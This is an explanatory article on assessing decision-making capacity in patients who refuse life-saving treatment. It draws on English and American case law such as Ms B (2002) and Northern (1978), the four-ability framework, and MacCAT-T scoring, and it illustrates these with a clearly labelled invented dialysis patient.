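# Assessing decision-making capacity when a patient refuses life-saving treatment

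## What does a capacity assessment settle when a patient refuses life-saving treatment?

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time well enough that others must honor it. In medicine, a patient's consent or refusal binds their doctors only if the patient has capacity. Otherwise, someone else decides. Assessors look for four abilities: understanding the illness and its treatment, appreciating that the facts apply to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a choice. In most encounters, nobody has reason to check. When a patient refuses life-saving treatment, the finding determines whether doctors must let the patient die or may treat them against their stated wish.

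The England and Wales High Court decided *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) on that finding alone. Ms B was a 43-year-old social work manager. In February 2001 a malformation of blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralyzed from the neck down and unable to breathe without a ventilator. Surgery in March restored some head movement and her ability to speak, and she asked the staff to switch the ventilator off. According to the medical evidence, her chance of breathing on her own was under 1%, so switching it off meant death, probably within hours. On 5 April she repeated the request formally through her solicitors.

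On 10 April a psychiatrist at the hospital found that Ms B had capacity, and on 11 April a second psychiatrist agreed. Staff began preparing to end her treatment and allowed her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. On 12 April the second psychiatrist amended her report to say that Ms B lacked capacity. The first then changed his to match, and the hospital stopped the preparations. Both saw her again in the early summer and reached no firm conclusion. On 8 August an independent psychiatrist, who saw Ms B at her request, found that she was not depressed and was competent to end her treatment. Ms B said that her wish had been the same throughout.

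From then on the hospital accepted that she had capacity but still kept her on the ventilator. The two intensive care consultants who gave evidence had come to know her well and could not bring themselves to switch it off. They offered one-way weaning, in which doctors reduce the number of breaths the machine supplies over about three weeks and never increase it again. Ms B refused because she considered this a slow and painful death, and she went to court in January 2002.

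The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, said early in her judgment that the case was about Ms B's mental capacity, not her best interests. The hospital's lawyer listed things that might have reduced that capacity: the months in intensive care, her total dependence on others, her anger at her treatment, her childhood, and signs of wavering, such as her relief in April when the plan to stop did not go ahead. The judge considered whether each had actually affected Ms B's capacity and found that none had. Ms B explained that she had been relieved not to have to say goodbye. On 22 March 2002 Butler-Sloss ruled that Ms B had had capacity since 8 August, that the hospital trust had treated her unlawfully since then, and that it owed her a small sum in damages. Nobody had challenged the April reports, so the court never decided whether the two psychiatrists had been right to change their minds.

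Dr Sensky, a psychiatrist who examined Ms B for the court, thought the clinicians should have started with her ability to make the decision, but had started with the fact that they could not endorse it. Butler-Sloss made the same point in her guidance for later cases, saying that a refusal may reflect a difference in values and that doctors must not let their own reaction to it cloud the question of capacity. Her ruling left Ms B free to change her mind, and the judge told her, diffidently, that she would have a lot to offer the community if she did.

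### Capacity, disclosure and voluntariness

A valid consent or refusal needs more than capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the checklist that many health professionals use: the patient has capacity, the doctor has disclosed the relevant information, the patient has understood it, and the choice is voluntary. Each condition can fail separately and requires a different response. For example, a patient whose doctors have told her too little needs a better explanation, but her decision-making abilities may be intact.

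In Ms B's case, a spinal surgeon accepted that she was mentally competent but argued that she could not give informed consent until she had experienced rehabilitation, which might take two years. His argument came close to treating disclosure and capacity as the same requirement. Butler-Sloss replied that people often have to choose before they have experienced the consequences. On the surgeon's view, no patient in Ms B's position could choose whether to enter a rehabilitation unit.

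Pressure from other people can also invalidate a refusal. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman refused a blood transfusion after a road accident. The court held her refusal invalid, partly because she had not been properly informed of the risks and partly because of her mother's undue influence, according to a 2011 account on The Small Places, a blog on capacity law. English judges have not settled how capacity relates to these other conditions. *The Relationship between Autonomy and Adult Mental Capacity*, an article in the Medical Law Review, finds that they sometimes treat capacity as enough for autonomy and sometimes require the person to be free of undue influence as well.

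Sources also disagree about whether "competence" and "capacity" mean different things. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018), a guide for American family doctors, reserves "competence" for what a court determines and "capacity" for what the treating physician determines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects that distinction because it doesn't hold in practice. A doctor's finding usually carries legal authority until someone challenges it, and many judges in treatment cases, like doctors, assess only the decision at hand. For decisions about treatment, the two words are interchangeable.

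### One decision, one time, yes or no

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, adults are presumed to have capacity, so anyone who wants to override a refusal must establish that the patient lacks it. English courts had held the same before the Act. The presumption protects the freedom adults have to make most choices for themselves, including choices that harm them. A medical test that large numbers of ordinary people failed would take that freedom away just when they fell ill. The Act also forbids treating anyone as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. Its official notes mention a setting in which the person is comfortable, or an expert who can help them express their views.

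Capacity is specific to a decision because different decisions make different demands on the patient. In an example from Barstow and colleagues, a patient may be able to consent to a new medicine but not to high-risk abdominal surgery. Capacity is also specific to a time because a patient's abilities can fluctuate. Someone may be confused for an hour after taking a drug but lucid before the next dose, and a person with moderate dementia may manage better in familiar company, so a fair assessor picks the best available moment. Because capacity is this specific, a general measure such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short set of questions about orientation and basic mental skills, cannot replace a capacity assessment. A very high or very low score is a useful clue, but a score in the middle is little help in judging whether a patient can make a given decision.

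However, health professionals in the study *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* described colleagues who treat capacity as one global trait, so a single finding could be applied to every later decision. The presumption of capacity may offer some protection against this. Some of the assessors in *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world*, an interview study from England and Wales, valued the presumption because it made them consider each decision afresh.

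Decision-making abilities come in degrees, but the finding has to be yes or no because either the patient's refusal stands or someone else decides. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence* attributes many muddled arguments about competence to writers who switch between the graded and yes-or-no senses of the word. A yes-or-no finding requires a threshold, and whether it should be higher for a fatal choice is a separate dispute. If two patients with nearly equal abilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, only one patient's refusal will stand. In a 2012 guest post for The Small Places, Allan Norman, a social worker and solicitor, compared the finding to a fork in a river and added that whoever frames the decision under assessment has a good deal of control over the answer.

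### Status, outcome and function

In the House of Lords case *R v C* (2009), Baroness Hale set out three ways of testing capacity, drawing on a 1995 report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A status test relies on a diagnosis or membership of a group. An outcome test relies on what the person decides. A functional test assesses whether, when the decision has to be made, the person can understand its nature and effects and use that information to choose.

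The Commission rejected the status test because it takes decisions away from people who are able to make them. Until then, English law had treated anyone under the Court of Protection, which managed the affairs of people with mental disorders, as unable to make a contract, whatever their ability. The Commission wrote that the outcome test "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". Applied to treatment, that test would make the right to refuse meaningless, since a refusal would count only when the assessor agreed with it. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation nevertheless believed that doctors were judging capacity this way.

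Medicine reached the same position by considering individual cases. A long-term dialysis patient with no prospect of a transplant may prefer death to a life she finds unbearable. Most dialysis patients choose otherwise, but her choice is understandable, and a confused patient might make the same one. An assessor cannot distinguish the two patients by their choice alone and has to find out how each of them reached it.

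England kept one element of the status test. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only if the inability to decide comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Law Commission wanted this condition to protect people who merely make odd choices. Critics of the condition feared that it would stigmatize people and that they would be judged incapable because of their diagnosis.

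The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities makes a more sweeping objection in *General comment No. 1* (2014), which rejects the functional test along with the other two. Lawyers often consider the functional test less discriminatory, as *The relationship between capacity and credibility* notes, because it does not treat everyone with a disability as lacking capacity. The committee argues that assessors apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and that it wrongly presumes anyone can accurately assess the inner workings of the mind. It wants people to be supported in making their own decisions and, where their wishes remain unknown after real effort, wants decisions to follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences. Boyle, in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*, cites a review in which every law reform body in the English-speaking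 world that had considered this position declined to adopt it. The point about accuracy is a good reason for caution but a weaker reason for having no test, because staff must still decide whether to act on a delirious patient's refusal of an antibiotic.

### The right to decide unwisely

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* writes a consequence of the functional test into law: nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". In American clinical guidance, Barstow and colleagues similarly tell doctors that patients do not have to make the "right" choice, but must show that they examined the relevant information rationally. By that standard, a Jehovah's Witness who does so may refuse a transfusion.

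Whether the outcome of a decision can count as evidence of incapacity is disputed. In *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, a 2015 case about a woman who refused life-saving dialysis, the judge held that the outcome is irrelevant to capacity. Boyle thinks this goes too far. Earlier appeal courts had allowed that a strange choice may be evidence of incapacity, or may be decisive when there are other grounds for doubt, and a ban on relying "merely" on the outcome implies that it may count for something. In an example Boyle borrows from the philosopher Natalie Banner, a man hears that a lorry is running the red lights, plainly understands, and steps into its path. He may have his reasons, but an onlooker would be right to suspect that something had gone wrong in how he used the information.

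Boyle's argument is more convincing, if only because the likely outcome of a patient's choice influences whether the patient is assessed at all. Barstow and colleagues list the refusal of a clearly beneficial treatment among the reasons for a formal assessment. If two patients have the same abilities, the one who accepts treatment may be presumed to have capacity without being tested, while the one who refuses has to defend that presumption. An unwise choice can be a fair reason to look more closely, but a finding of incapacity has to rest on some failure in how the patient decided.

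### After a finding of incapacity

When a patient lacks capacity, someone else makes the decision. In the United States, doctors look first for an advance directive, which records the patient's earlier wishes, then for someone the patient appointed to decide, and then for the closest relative, usually in the order of spouse, adult children, parents and siblings. Up to 16% of patients in intensive care have neither a known relative nor an appointee, and a court may have to name someone. If waiting would risk death or serious harm, doctors may treat at once. In England and Wales, anyone acting for the patient must act in the patient's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would work.

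The present wishes of a patient who lacks capacity still count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who argues that many people in the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease still care about things even though they can no longer follow the facts of a treatment decision, and that those deciding for them should serve those concerns. Forcing treatment can also be unwise even when the law permits it. Treatment may fail without the patient's cooperation, and someone with a chronic mental illness who will need care again may stop trusting the people who give it. Because of these risks, a treatment that looked clearly beneficial may not be worth imposing.

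A wrong assessment in either direction mainly harms the patient. If the assessor wrongly finds capacity, the patient dies because of a choice caused by delirium or illness, whereas a patient wrongly found to lack capacity undergoes treatment they had every right to refuse and loses authority over their own life. Death makes the first error irreversible. After the second, doctors can reassess the patient, as they did Ms B, but they cannot undo months on a ventilator or the amputation of a leg. Not all patients whose refusals are overridden complain afterwards. The spinal surgeon in Ms B's case had known newly injured patients who asked to die and were later grateful that nobody had complied, though none of those in his study went home still dependent on a ventilator.

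Doctors often miss incapacity. Across eight studies that Barstow and colleagues cite, physicians identified only 42% of the patients whom a formal evaluation found incapable, and about 26% of inpatients on medical wards lack capacity. Those figures cover broad groups of patients, so they are weak evidence of how often doctors misjudge people who refuse life-saving treatment. When a case is still doubtful after a full evaluation, Barstow and colleagues advise doctors to err on the patient's side. Until the question is settled, Butler-Sloss's guidance is that doctors care for the patient in what they judge to be the patient's best interests, and that they must resolve the doubt as soon as possible.

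## What are the four abilities, and how can each one fail?

American psychiatrists, psychologists and lawyers developed the list of four abilities between the 1970s and the 1990s from a looser set of competing tests.

In *Tests of competency to consent to treatment* (1977), Roth, Meisel and Lidz described five tests then in use. A patient might count as competent for showing any choice at all, making a "reasonable" choice, having "rational" reasons, being able to understand the information, or actually having understood it. They found that the circumstances in which competence was questioned determined which parts of which tests mattered. Two doctors using different recognized tests could therefore reach opposite findings about the same patient.

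*Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988) set out the four abilities that are now standard. It made appreciation a separate ability and dropped the test of whether the patient's choice was "reasonable". *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 1996) later rejected that test because it would count an unpopular choice against the person who made it, which is much the same reason the Law Commission gave against the outcome test.

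American law already used the four abilities, in varying combinations. Berg and colleagues found that courts and legislatures always included understanding and included reasoning least often. The combination a state uses can decide a case. In 1992 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a man with schizophrenia was incompetent because he denied his illness and so could not appreciate his need for medication. Two years later the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated a patient's denial of illness as irrelevant because the state's statute required only that the patient understand the medication's advantages, disadvantages and alternatives.

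Grisso and Appelbaum turned the list into a guide for clinicians in a 1998 book, *Assessing Competence to Consent to Treatment*. The list remains current. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same four criteria to ambulance crews whose patients refuse to go to hospital.

English law uses a different list. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people are unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. "Understand" and "communicate" match two of the American abilities. The American list does not include retention separately, but a patient who forgets each fact as soon as they hear it will fail on understanding. "Use or weigh" covers reasoning and at least part of appreciation.

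The fit is loose because the Act has no separate phrase for appreciation. Berg and colleagues noticed this in the Law Commission's 1995 proposals, whose explanations of "understand" and "use" both included seeing the information's relevance to oneself. They asked how an assessor should classify a man who understands everything about schizophrenia and argues logically, but refuses treatment because he thinks his "brain has been blackened". On the American list, he fails appreciation. An English assessor might reach the same finding under either phrase, but the American label is more useful to whoever has to help him, since a clearer explanation is unlikely to change his belief about his brain.

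### A refusal that passes

Joan Pickering, an invented patient, is a 72-year-old retired school cook whose kidneys have failed. Her doctors recommend dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood for about four hours, three times a week. She would probably live for some years with dialysis, but she will die within weeks without it. She declines. The questions below are adapted from *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007).

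| Ability | The assessor's question | Mrs. Pickering's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | In your own words, what is wrong, what is the treatment, and what happens without it? | "My kidneys have packed up. The machine does their job three mornings a week, and you sleep at home. Without it the waste builds up and kills you." |
| Appreciation | What do you believe will happen to you if you are not treated? | "I'll be dead in a few weeks. With the machine I might get a few years." |
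| Reasoning | What makes refusing better for you than dialysis? | "I want to be in my own house with my dog. I'd rather have a few weeks of that than years of hospitals." |
| Expressing a choice | What have you decided? | "No dialysis." She says the same the next day. |

She has passed all four tests, so her refusal stands even if her doctors think she is giving up too much for the dog. In each version below, only one of her answers changes.

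### Understanding

Understanding is the ability to grasp the disclosed facts about the illness, the treatment and the alternatives, including doing nothing. Berg and colleagues limit it to comprehending those facts as information. Appelbaum recommends asking the patient to paraphrase the facts. This is a better test than repetition because a patient can repeat a sentence without knowing what it means.

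Suppose Mrs. Pickering says that dialysis means moving into the hospital and never coming home. Her doctor explains again, drawing the week as seven boxes and shading the three mornings she would spend on dialysis, but she repeats the same account. Her other answers sound sensible, and her refusal follows from her wish to be at home. But she is refusing a treatment that nobody has offered her, because she could keep living at home on the dialysis her doctor described.

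An assessor can easily mistake a lack of schooling for a failure of understanding. Tunzi (2001), in *Can the Patient Decide?*, a guide for family doctors, points out that people with little education or little experience of hospitals may miss some of the risks or alternatives and still understand enough to decide. Mrs. Pickering does not need to know the word "uremia" or explain what a kidney filters. Appelbaum reports a study in which cancer outpatients with fewer years of education performed worse on competence assessments. That result may partly reflect how hard the explanation was, which is a reason to explain the facts more plainly before scoring anyone's answers.

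Under *Persons who lack capacity*, the part of the Act that contains the test, someone who can retain the information only for a short period may still be able to decide. If Mrs. Pickering remembers the facts throughout a morning's conversation but forgets them by supper, she could still decide that morning. It then matters whether she reaches the same decision when somebody explains the facts again.

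### Appreciation

Appreciation is the ability to recognize that the facts apply to oneself. An assessor tests it by asking patients what they believe, whereas questions about what they have been told test understanding. Appelbaum's questions include what patients believe is wrong with their health, what they think treatment is likely to do for them, and why they think the doctor recommended it.

In the version where appreciation fails, Mrs. Pickering explains kidney failure correctly and agrees that it kills people who go without dialysis, but says, "But mine are only tired. They'll be right by spring." The evidence against this, including her yellowing skin, swollen ankles and a month of blood tests, does not change her mind. She still prefers home to hospital, without recognizing that she is choosing between home and staying alive.

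Mary Northern's case shows how hard it can be to isolate this ability. In January 1978 she was 72 and in a Nashville hospital with gangrene in both feet after frostbite and burns. Her surgeons wanted to amputate, she refused, and the state asked for authority to consent on her behalf. The Tennessee Court of Appeals, in *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978), put her chance of survival at 5% to 10% without the operation and about 50% with it. A psychiatrist found her generally lucid and sane, but she tended to believe that her feet were black from soot or dirt, and she was adamant that they would heal.

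Two of the judges visited her in intensive care, where she looked at her feet but would not acknowledge that the flesh was dead. When one judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, she answered, "possibly." The court found her intelligent and articulate but incompetent on this one subject. It authorized a state official to consent if her two surgeons certified that only immediate amputation would save her life. The judges said they would have honored her refusal if she had shown that she understood her condition. Complications had made surgery more dangerous, so the surgeons never operated. She died on 1 May of a clot from the gangrenous tissue.

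Abernethy (1984), in *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency*, questioned the finding that Northern lacked capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates failed appreciation with a case based on her article: a confused woman with dementia can repeat what her surgeons say about her gangrenous feet but talks about what she will do once they have healed. The accounts in the court record conflict. Northern's court-appointed guardian described a woman with a good memory and a sound mind, while her surgeons wrote that she did not understand how severe her disease was. One judge doubted that she understood even that her doctors thought her life was in danger, which would be a failure of understanding as well as appreciation.

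The court also wrote repeatedly that Northern was "unable or unwilling" to face the facts, but only inability is a ground for taking the decision away from a patient. A frightened patient whom everyone is urging toward an operation may refuse to discuss it while knowing full well what is wrong. Abernethy wanted a much stricter standard, under which doctors could override a refusal only if the patient could not absorb information on emotionally neutral subjects or make ordinary decisions unrelated to the crisis. Northern would have kept her right to refuse under it. So would the version of Mrs. Pickering who believes her kidneys are only tired, provided she could still manage her shopping. That standard seems too strict, because a delusion can be confined to the thing the patient has to decide about. Establishing that the patient cannot accept the facts answers Abernethy's worry better than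 requiring that she be confused about everything else.

Appreciation does not require agreement with the doctor. In the same year as Northern's case, a Massachusetts court upheld Rosaria Candura's refusal to have a gangrenous leg amputated. According to Berg and colleagues, she accurately believed that she had gangrene and would probably die without surgery. Patients may also reject a doctor's label. In another example from Berg and colleagues, a man accepts that he hears voices and needs medication to stop them but objects to the word "schizophrenia". Tunzi suggests asking whether the patient thinks the treatment is best for her, and Mrs. Pickering could answer no without showing a lack of appreciation. How far a patient may doubt the diagnosis or prognosis itself is more contentious.

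Patients who want treatment can also fail appreciation. Tunzi describes a 78-year-old man with widespread cancer who asked for a biopsy of his pancreas. Even when he was lucid, and after repeated explanations, he was convinced that "the test" would cure him. His doctors found that he lacked capacity to consent, and his wife, whom he had appointed to decide for him, declined the biopsy.

### Reasoning

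Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences in light of one's own aims. Assessors ask how the patient reached her decision, why one option is better than the other, and which considerations matter most to her. Berg and colleagues call reasoning the hardest of the four abilities to turn into a workable test.

Suppose Mrs. Pickering understands dialysis and believes she will die without it, but explains her refusal this way: "What I want most is to see my granddaughter married in June. The machine would get me there. So I'm not having it." The assessor asks whether anything about dialysis would spoil the wedding, or whether something else matters more. She says no and repeats herself. Her refusal defeats the only aim she has given, and she cannot give another reason for it. If she had replied that she could not bear the needles even for June, her refusal would have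 followed from her reasons. An assessor can therefore use one follow-up question to distinguish a patient who cannot reason from one who has left out a step, and may record the wrong finding without it.

A patient passes the reasoning test if her decision follows from her reasons. Berg and colleagues would pass a patient who reasons logically from a false premise, because her mistake belongs under understanding or appreciation. Benjamin Freedman, in a 1981 article they cite, also wanted the premises to be acceptable. Berg and colleagues' version is safer, because an assessor who may reject unacceptable premises could reject "I would rather die at home" as well as "my kidneys are only tired", and the test would start to measure whether the patient shares the assessor's values.

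Reaching the answer that doctors hoped for doesn't show that a patient reasoned well, either. Mrs. Pickering might accept dialysis because the curtains in the unit are blue and she has always considered blue lucky. She would have compared her options no better than in the wedding version.

### Expressing a choice

The last and least demanding ability is to communicate a decision and keep to it long enough for others to act on it. Appelbaum asks whether the patient has decided, what the decision is, and, if there is none, what is making it hard to decide. Berg and colleagues note that testing this ability alone would protect patients' freedom most, but would also pass many who decide very badly.

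Here Mrs. Pickering gives the same first three answers as before. When asked what she has decided, she says no. Twenty minutes later she tells the nurse to fetch the machine, and when it arrives she sends it away. This goes on for two days, though nothing about her illness or her wishes has changed. Her doctors cannot carry out her decision because she changes it before they can set up the equipment.

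Changing one's mind doesn't by itself show incapacity. If a patient refuses on Monday, talks to her daughter and accepts on Wednesday, she has made two decisions, and the second one counts. But Appelbaum treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of incapacity when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them.

A patient can express a choice without speaking. Age UK's *One minute guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives blinking an eye and squeezing a hand as examples, and adds that assessors must make every effort to find a way of communicating before concluding that a patient lacks capacity only because they cannot communicate. This matters because a patient who is awake but almost completely paralyzed may understand, appreciate and reason with no impairment.

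Fluent speech can also hide a failure in another ability. Appelbaum and Roth (1981), in *Clinical Issues in the Assessment of Competency*, describe a 51-year-old woman who came into hospital after threatening her husband. She looked well and denied any problem in her thinking. The psychiatrist saw what was wrong only when her husband and her doctor described two years of escalating delusions. Appelbaum and Roth concluded that an assessment is incomplete until someone who knows the patient at home has confirmed the history.

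### Why the tests have to be easy

All four abilities can be defined more demandingly, and some of the stricter definitions are intuitively appealing. *Deciding for Others* (1989), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, describes appreciation as including a sense of what it would be like to live in each possible future. Mrs. Pickering seems to need exactly that, because she has never had dialysis and is refusing years of it based on a guess.

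Most people are poor at predicting how they will feel in the future, a skill psychologists call affective forecasting, according to a long series of studies cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If capacity required an accurate forecast, most healthy adults would lack capacity for most serious medical decisions. The spinal surgeon who wanted Ms B to experience rehabilitation first came close to setting this requirement. A patient who agrees to dialysis can predict no better how she will feel after more than a year of it, but doctors are unlikely to delay her treatment for that reason.

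Strict tests of reasoning and understanding would also fail many ordinary adults, because people contradict themselves, misjudge probabilities and sign consent forms they have not understood. A patient normally has to pass on all four abilities, which makes strict tests even harder to pass. If 80% of ordinary adults could pass a demanding test of each ability, and the results were independent, only about 41% would pass all four. The abilities tend to go together, so the true figure would be higher, but the test would still wrongly disqualify a large share of ordinary adults.

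Theorists therefore accept that, on any acceptable account, most ordinary adults have capacity most of the time, a constraint the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls inclusivity. Appelbaum would reserve a finding of incompetence for patients who perform at the very bottom of the range. Setting the threshold by how people generally perform is a political decision about how much bad decision-making to tolerate. Appelbaum says that, ideally, society would set the level by judging how to balance patients' autonomy against their protection. Some philosophers and clinicians think the problem is that the list of abilities leaves out factors such as the patient's emotions and values, and they would add to it.

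### What to try before a failure counts

A wrong answer shows that the patient failed on one occasion, and the cause may be something other than a lack of ability. Appelbaum and Grisso argued in 1988 that patients must have the chance to show how well they can function at their best. Several remedies for such problems are simple enough to try on an ordinary ward.

The assessor should first find out what the patient has been told. In a large hospital, each member of staff may have told her only part of the facts, so Appelbaum and Roth advise having someone, preferably the doctor in charge, explain them again while the assessor is present. One of their patients, a 37-year-old man with a fractured skull and bleeding around the brain, first agreed to surgery and then refused it with vague remarks such as "Of course, everyone dies." Nobody could tell whether he was confused or badly informed.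 His neurosurgeon explained the operation again slowly and in detail, and found that the man believed their earlier conversations had been about getting a loan. This confirmed that his understanding was impaired, but a patient who had only been badly informed might have understood after the same explanation.

Understanding also depends on how the facts are explained. Under the Act, a patient who can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures counts as able to understand. A patient who speaks another language needs an interpreter, and the checklist that McNeilly and colleagues propose for ambulance crews includes an entry for whether one took part. Clinicians using the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a short assessment form that Tunzi recommends, deal with communication barriers and answer the patient's questions before they start.

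Doctors then look for causes they can treat. Delirium, a state of acute confusion, often has a physical cause, and Appelbaum lists fever, lack of oxygen, sedation and uremia among the conditions that can impair a patient's thinking. Recovery can be quick, and McNeilly and colleagues discuss patients who wake after an injection of glucose for low blood sugar or of naloxone for an opioid overdose. If these patients then have capacity, even briefly, ambulance crews must respect a refusal of further care.

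Uremia, the build-up of waste in the blood when the kidneys fail, can cause confusion, and the treatment for it is the dialysis Mrs. Pickering is refusing. If she became confused before anyone had assessed her, a few sessions might clear her head enough for her to refuse the rest. Her doctors could justify those sessions only on the ground that she lacked capacity at the time. They could not impose dialysis while she was lucid just to see whether her thinking improved. They could stop a sedative or treat an infection first, and they would do well to ask for her decision early, while her answers are still clear.

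A patient who is able to express a choice may not do so because of who is asking. Appelbaum and Roth describe a 26-year-old Black woman with diabetes and an infected leg who was furious at being in hospital and refused to speak to a white psychiatric consultant. She cooperated a little more after a Black doctor saw her, but became willing to discuss antibiotics only after talking with a Black maintenance worker she already knew. She never showed any interest in the psychiatrist. An assessor would have been wrong to treat her silence as an inability to express a choice.

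Finally, except in emergencies, the assessor should interview the patient at least twice, on different days, as Appelbaum and Roth recommend. They describe a 55-year-old man with depression who was mute and had stopped eating and drinking. His doctors planned an emergency court hearing so that they could give him electroconvulsive therapy. The next day he began to talk, gave a complete medical history and discussed the treatment's risks and alternatives. He fell silent again before the treatment could start, so the finding from a single interview would have depended on the day it took place.

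Repeated interviews also carry a risk, as another of their cases shows. A 74-year-old woman with a long history of delusions had a lump in her breast. She refused surgery, saying the surgeon had phoned and admitted that he wanted to operate only because his wife needed money. The surgeon had made no such call, and the examiner judged her refusal incompetent. A month later she still believed in the call but gave different reasons for refusing. She was afraid of dying on the table and said she had led a full life, and she knew the cancer might kill her. The examiner now thought her refusal was probably competent. At a staff conference to review the case, she spoke of her dread that everyone would abandon her. After the staff had listened, she agreed to the operation, and a nurse she knew promised to keep visiting her.

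She recovered well, and the conversation about her fear was worth having. But her refusal was probably competent and still led to another review, while her acceptance ended the process. A second interview protects patients only if the assessor would be just as willing to re-interview a patient who accepted treatment, and would stop once a patient had given a sound refusal twice.

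## How does the MacCAT-T work, and how far do assessors agree?

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is a 15- to 20-minute structured interview that rates the four abilities for the decision a patient faces. It gives clinicians a common method. Without one, a finding may depend on which clinician sees the patient. In *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, Mather, Ece and colleagues (2025) reviewed the tools researchers use with older adults and found the MacCAT-T in 22 articles, more than any other tool.

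### The interview, step by step

Before the interview, the assessor reads the patient's notes and talks to the treating team. The assessor then prepares a short account of the diagnosis, the recommended treatment, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives. Assessors ask every patient much the same questions, using the facts of that patient's case.

The assessor decides how many facts to include in the interview. Dornan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, offered patients in a secure psychiatric hospital in Dublin a choice between one antipsychotic, another antipsychotic and no medication. Each option came with two advantages and two disadvantages, so patients had 12 pieces of information to take in. A longer list would have made the interview harder.

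The assessor tells the patient the facts in parts, starting with the illness, and after each part asks her to explain it in her own words. If she leaves something out or gets it wrong, the assessor explains it again and asks once more.

Splitting up the facts reduces the strain on memory but doesn't remove it. When researchers used the interview at the Maudsley Hospital in London, some psychiatric patients had to concentrate so hard on the disclosure that the interview may have tested their memory more than their understanding. Earlier studies had found that adding an information sheet to the spoken explanation significantly improved some people's performance. Other Maudsley patients already knew the facts and found it demeaning to repeat them. The researchers suggested first asking patients what they already know, and shortening the disclosure for those who know the facts well.

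The assessor also asks what the patient believes. After the patient has paraphrased the facts about her illness, the assessor asks whether she thinks they are true of her. After going over the facts about treatment, the assessor asks whether she thinks it might help her, and why.

The assessor then asks which option she prefers and what makes it better than the others. The assessor also asks how the options would affect her everyday life, so she has to go beyond the facts she has just heard. Finally, the assessor asks for her choice again and judges whether it follows from her reasons.

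Each item scores 2 for an adequate answer, 1 for a partial one and 0 for an inadequate one. According to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, the most a patient can score is 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. An assessor might score Mrs. Pickering, the invented patient who refuses dialysis, like this:

| Scale | Item | Mrs. Pickering's answer | Score |
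|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (0–6) | Illness | "My kidneys have packed up. The waste builds up and kills you." | 2 |
| | Treatment | "The machine does their job three mornings a week, and you sleep at home." | 2 |
| | Benefits and risks | "It keeps you going a few years, but it wears you out." She forgets the risk of infection, even after a second explanation. | 1 |
| Appreciation (0–4) | Illness | "I'll be dead in a few weeks." | 2 |
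| | Treatment | "With the machine I might get a few years." | 2 |
| Reasoning (0–8) | Consequences of the options | "No machine means a few weeks at home with my dog. The machine means years of hospitals." | 2 |
| | Comparison | "I'd rather have the few weeks." | 2 |
| | Effects on everyday life | "I'd lose three mornings and be too tired to walk the dog after. Without it, I'll soon want someone to do my shopping." | 2 |
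| | Consistency of choice and reasons | Her refusal follows from what she has said. | 2 |
| Expressing a choice (0–2) | Choice | "No dialysis." | 2 |

She scores 5 out of 6 for understanding and full marks on the other three scales. The lost point hardly matters, because the risk she forgot is one more reason to refuse. She could lose the same point for forgetting that dialysis would keep her alive, and that mistake would matter a great deal. An assessor therefore has to look at what the patient got wrong as well as at the score.

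### Why there is no total and no pass mark

The MacCAT-T manual provides neither a total score nor a threshold for capacity, though some summaries of the tool don't reflect this. For example, *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, a collection of summary sheets, describes a total score that reflects the patient's ability to consent.

Mrs. Pickering's scores show the problem with adding the scales together. Her total is 19 out of 20. In the version where she explains kidney failure correctly but insists that her own kidneys are "only tired", she could lose all four points for appreciation and still total 15. A weary patient who believes she is dying but gives a partial answer to every question would total only 10, although she might grasp enough of the essentials to decide. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment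 tool for treatment*, avoided totals because a low score on one scale can suggest incapacity whatever the others show.

Patients can score well on one scale and poorly on another. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with Alzheimer's disease averaged 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the benefits and risks of treatment. Most of them could state a choice clearly, but this was little evidence that they understood it.

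A total score can still be useful for following a group of patients over time. Dornan and colleagues added up the scores for understanding, reasoning and appreciation for 37 patients and found that the average total rose from 8.9 to 12.1 out of 18 between two interviews, typically about six months apart. Over that time, the number of patients whose own psychiatrists considered them unable to make a treatment choice fell from nine to two. Nobody had to use the totals to decide whether a particular patient's refusal would stand.

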